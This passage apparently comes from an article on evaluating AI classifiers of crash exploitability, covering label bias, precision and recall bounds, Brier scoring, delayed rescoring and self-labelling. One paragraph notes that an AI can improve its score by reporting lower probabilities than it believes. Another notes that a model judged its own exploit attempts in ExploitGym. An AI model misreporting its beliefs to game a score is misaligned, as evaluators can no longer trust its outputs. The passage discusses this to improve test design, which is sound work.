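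Failed attempts to exploit a crash can bias estimated recall in either direction. A missed exploit lowers the estimate if the crash was flagged and raises it if the crash was rejected.

### Comparing test designs

An audit can be combined with any of the designs below.

| Design | Main cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score only confirmed cases | Justifying the negatives | Confirmed cases may be unusually easy to judge |
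| Report upper and lower bounds | Almost none | Little, but the range may be too wide to use |
| Score probabilities | Exploit attempts on a sample | Results apply to one attacker and budget |
| Freeze labels and rescore later | Storing builds and repeating failed attempts | Early scores still treat some exploitable bugs as negatives |
| Use separate AIs for labelling and triage | A second model and some human checks | Different models may share false beliefs |

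An evaluator can measure recall on crashes with working exploits and the false positive rate on crashes with justified negatives, leaving out the unknowns. Hui and Walter tried a similar shortcut with tuberculosis tests, estimating false positives from a group with little tuberculosis and false negatives from a group with a lot. For the newer skin test, this gave a false positive rate of 1.7% and a false negative rate of 3.4%, close to the full model's 1.6% and 3.1%. The shortcut is less reliable for crashes, because a justified negative, such as a bug in unreachable code, may be much easier to reject than a typical harmless bug. Calculating precision also requires knowing what share of crashes in the real workload are exploitable. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 79% if 30% of crashes are exploitable but only 50% if 10% are.

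The evaluator can bound the AI's scores by counting the crashes with unknown labels first in the least favourable way, then in the most favourable. Before the audit, the example AI's precision lies between 26% and 100%, and its recall between 12% and 97%. The ranges are wide because the 100 positive labels provide little information about the other 900 crashes. If the positive labels are right, the bounds hold without any assumption about who publishes exploits.

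Asking an AI for a probability doesn't fix a bad label. If unlabelled bugs count as not exploitable, the AI gets its best score by reporting lower probabilities than it believes, to match the labelling rate. The evaluator can avoid this by asking for the probability of an event whose outcome the test will determine, such as a named model exploiting the crash within two hours on a stated build, so that a failed attempt is correctly labelled "no".

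The Brier score suits such questions. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On the 50 audited crashes, an AI that gave each one a probability of 72% would average 0.20, while one that always answered 100% would average 0.28. The score measures how well the AI predicts whether that attacker succeeds, which is a narrower question than whether the crash is exploitable but has a definite answer.

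The evaluator stores the AI's verdicts, publishes a score with dated labels, and later rescores the same verdicts against updated labels. Suppose new exploits raise the number of crashes labelled exploitable in the example from 100 to 160, and the AI had flagged 144 of the 160. Its measured precision would rise from 26% to 42% without any change in its answers. Running the AI again would be a different test, because a newer version might have had access to the exploits.

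Later attempts to exploit a crash also need the original software. Mei and colleagues report that 63% of the old vulnerable versions in their comparison failed to build with existing tools. *ARVO* can reproduce 81% of the bugs its developers attempted. CyberGym, the source of most of ExploitGym's open-source bugs, uses ARVO's data.

The accuracy of a verdict can also depend on when it is made. On the day of disclosure, the classifier built by Suciu and colleagues ranked the average bug without a known exploit above 44% of the exploited bugs disclosed around the same time. Ten days later, after people had published more about the bugs, the figure was 14%. A fair comparison of two AI systems therefore requires giving them information from the same date.

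An AI should not label its own test, because it would make the same mistakes in the labels and in its answers. Wang and colleagues partly followed this principle in ExploitGym, where models from two companies judged most attempts, but Claude Opus 4.6 alone judged its own attempts. Using another company's model removes the most direct overlap, but the two models may still share some mistakes. Exploit attempts and human checks on a random sample of the labels can reveal these mistakes, including when the models agree.
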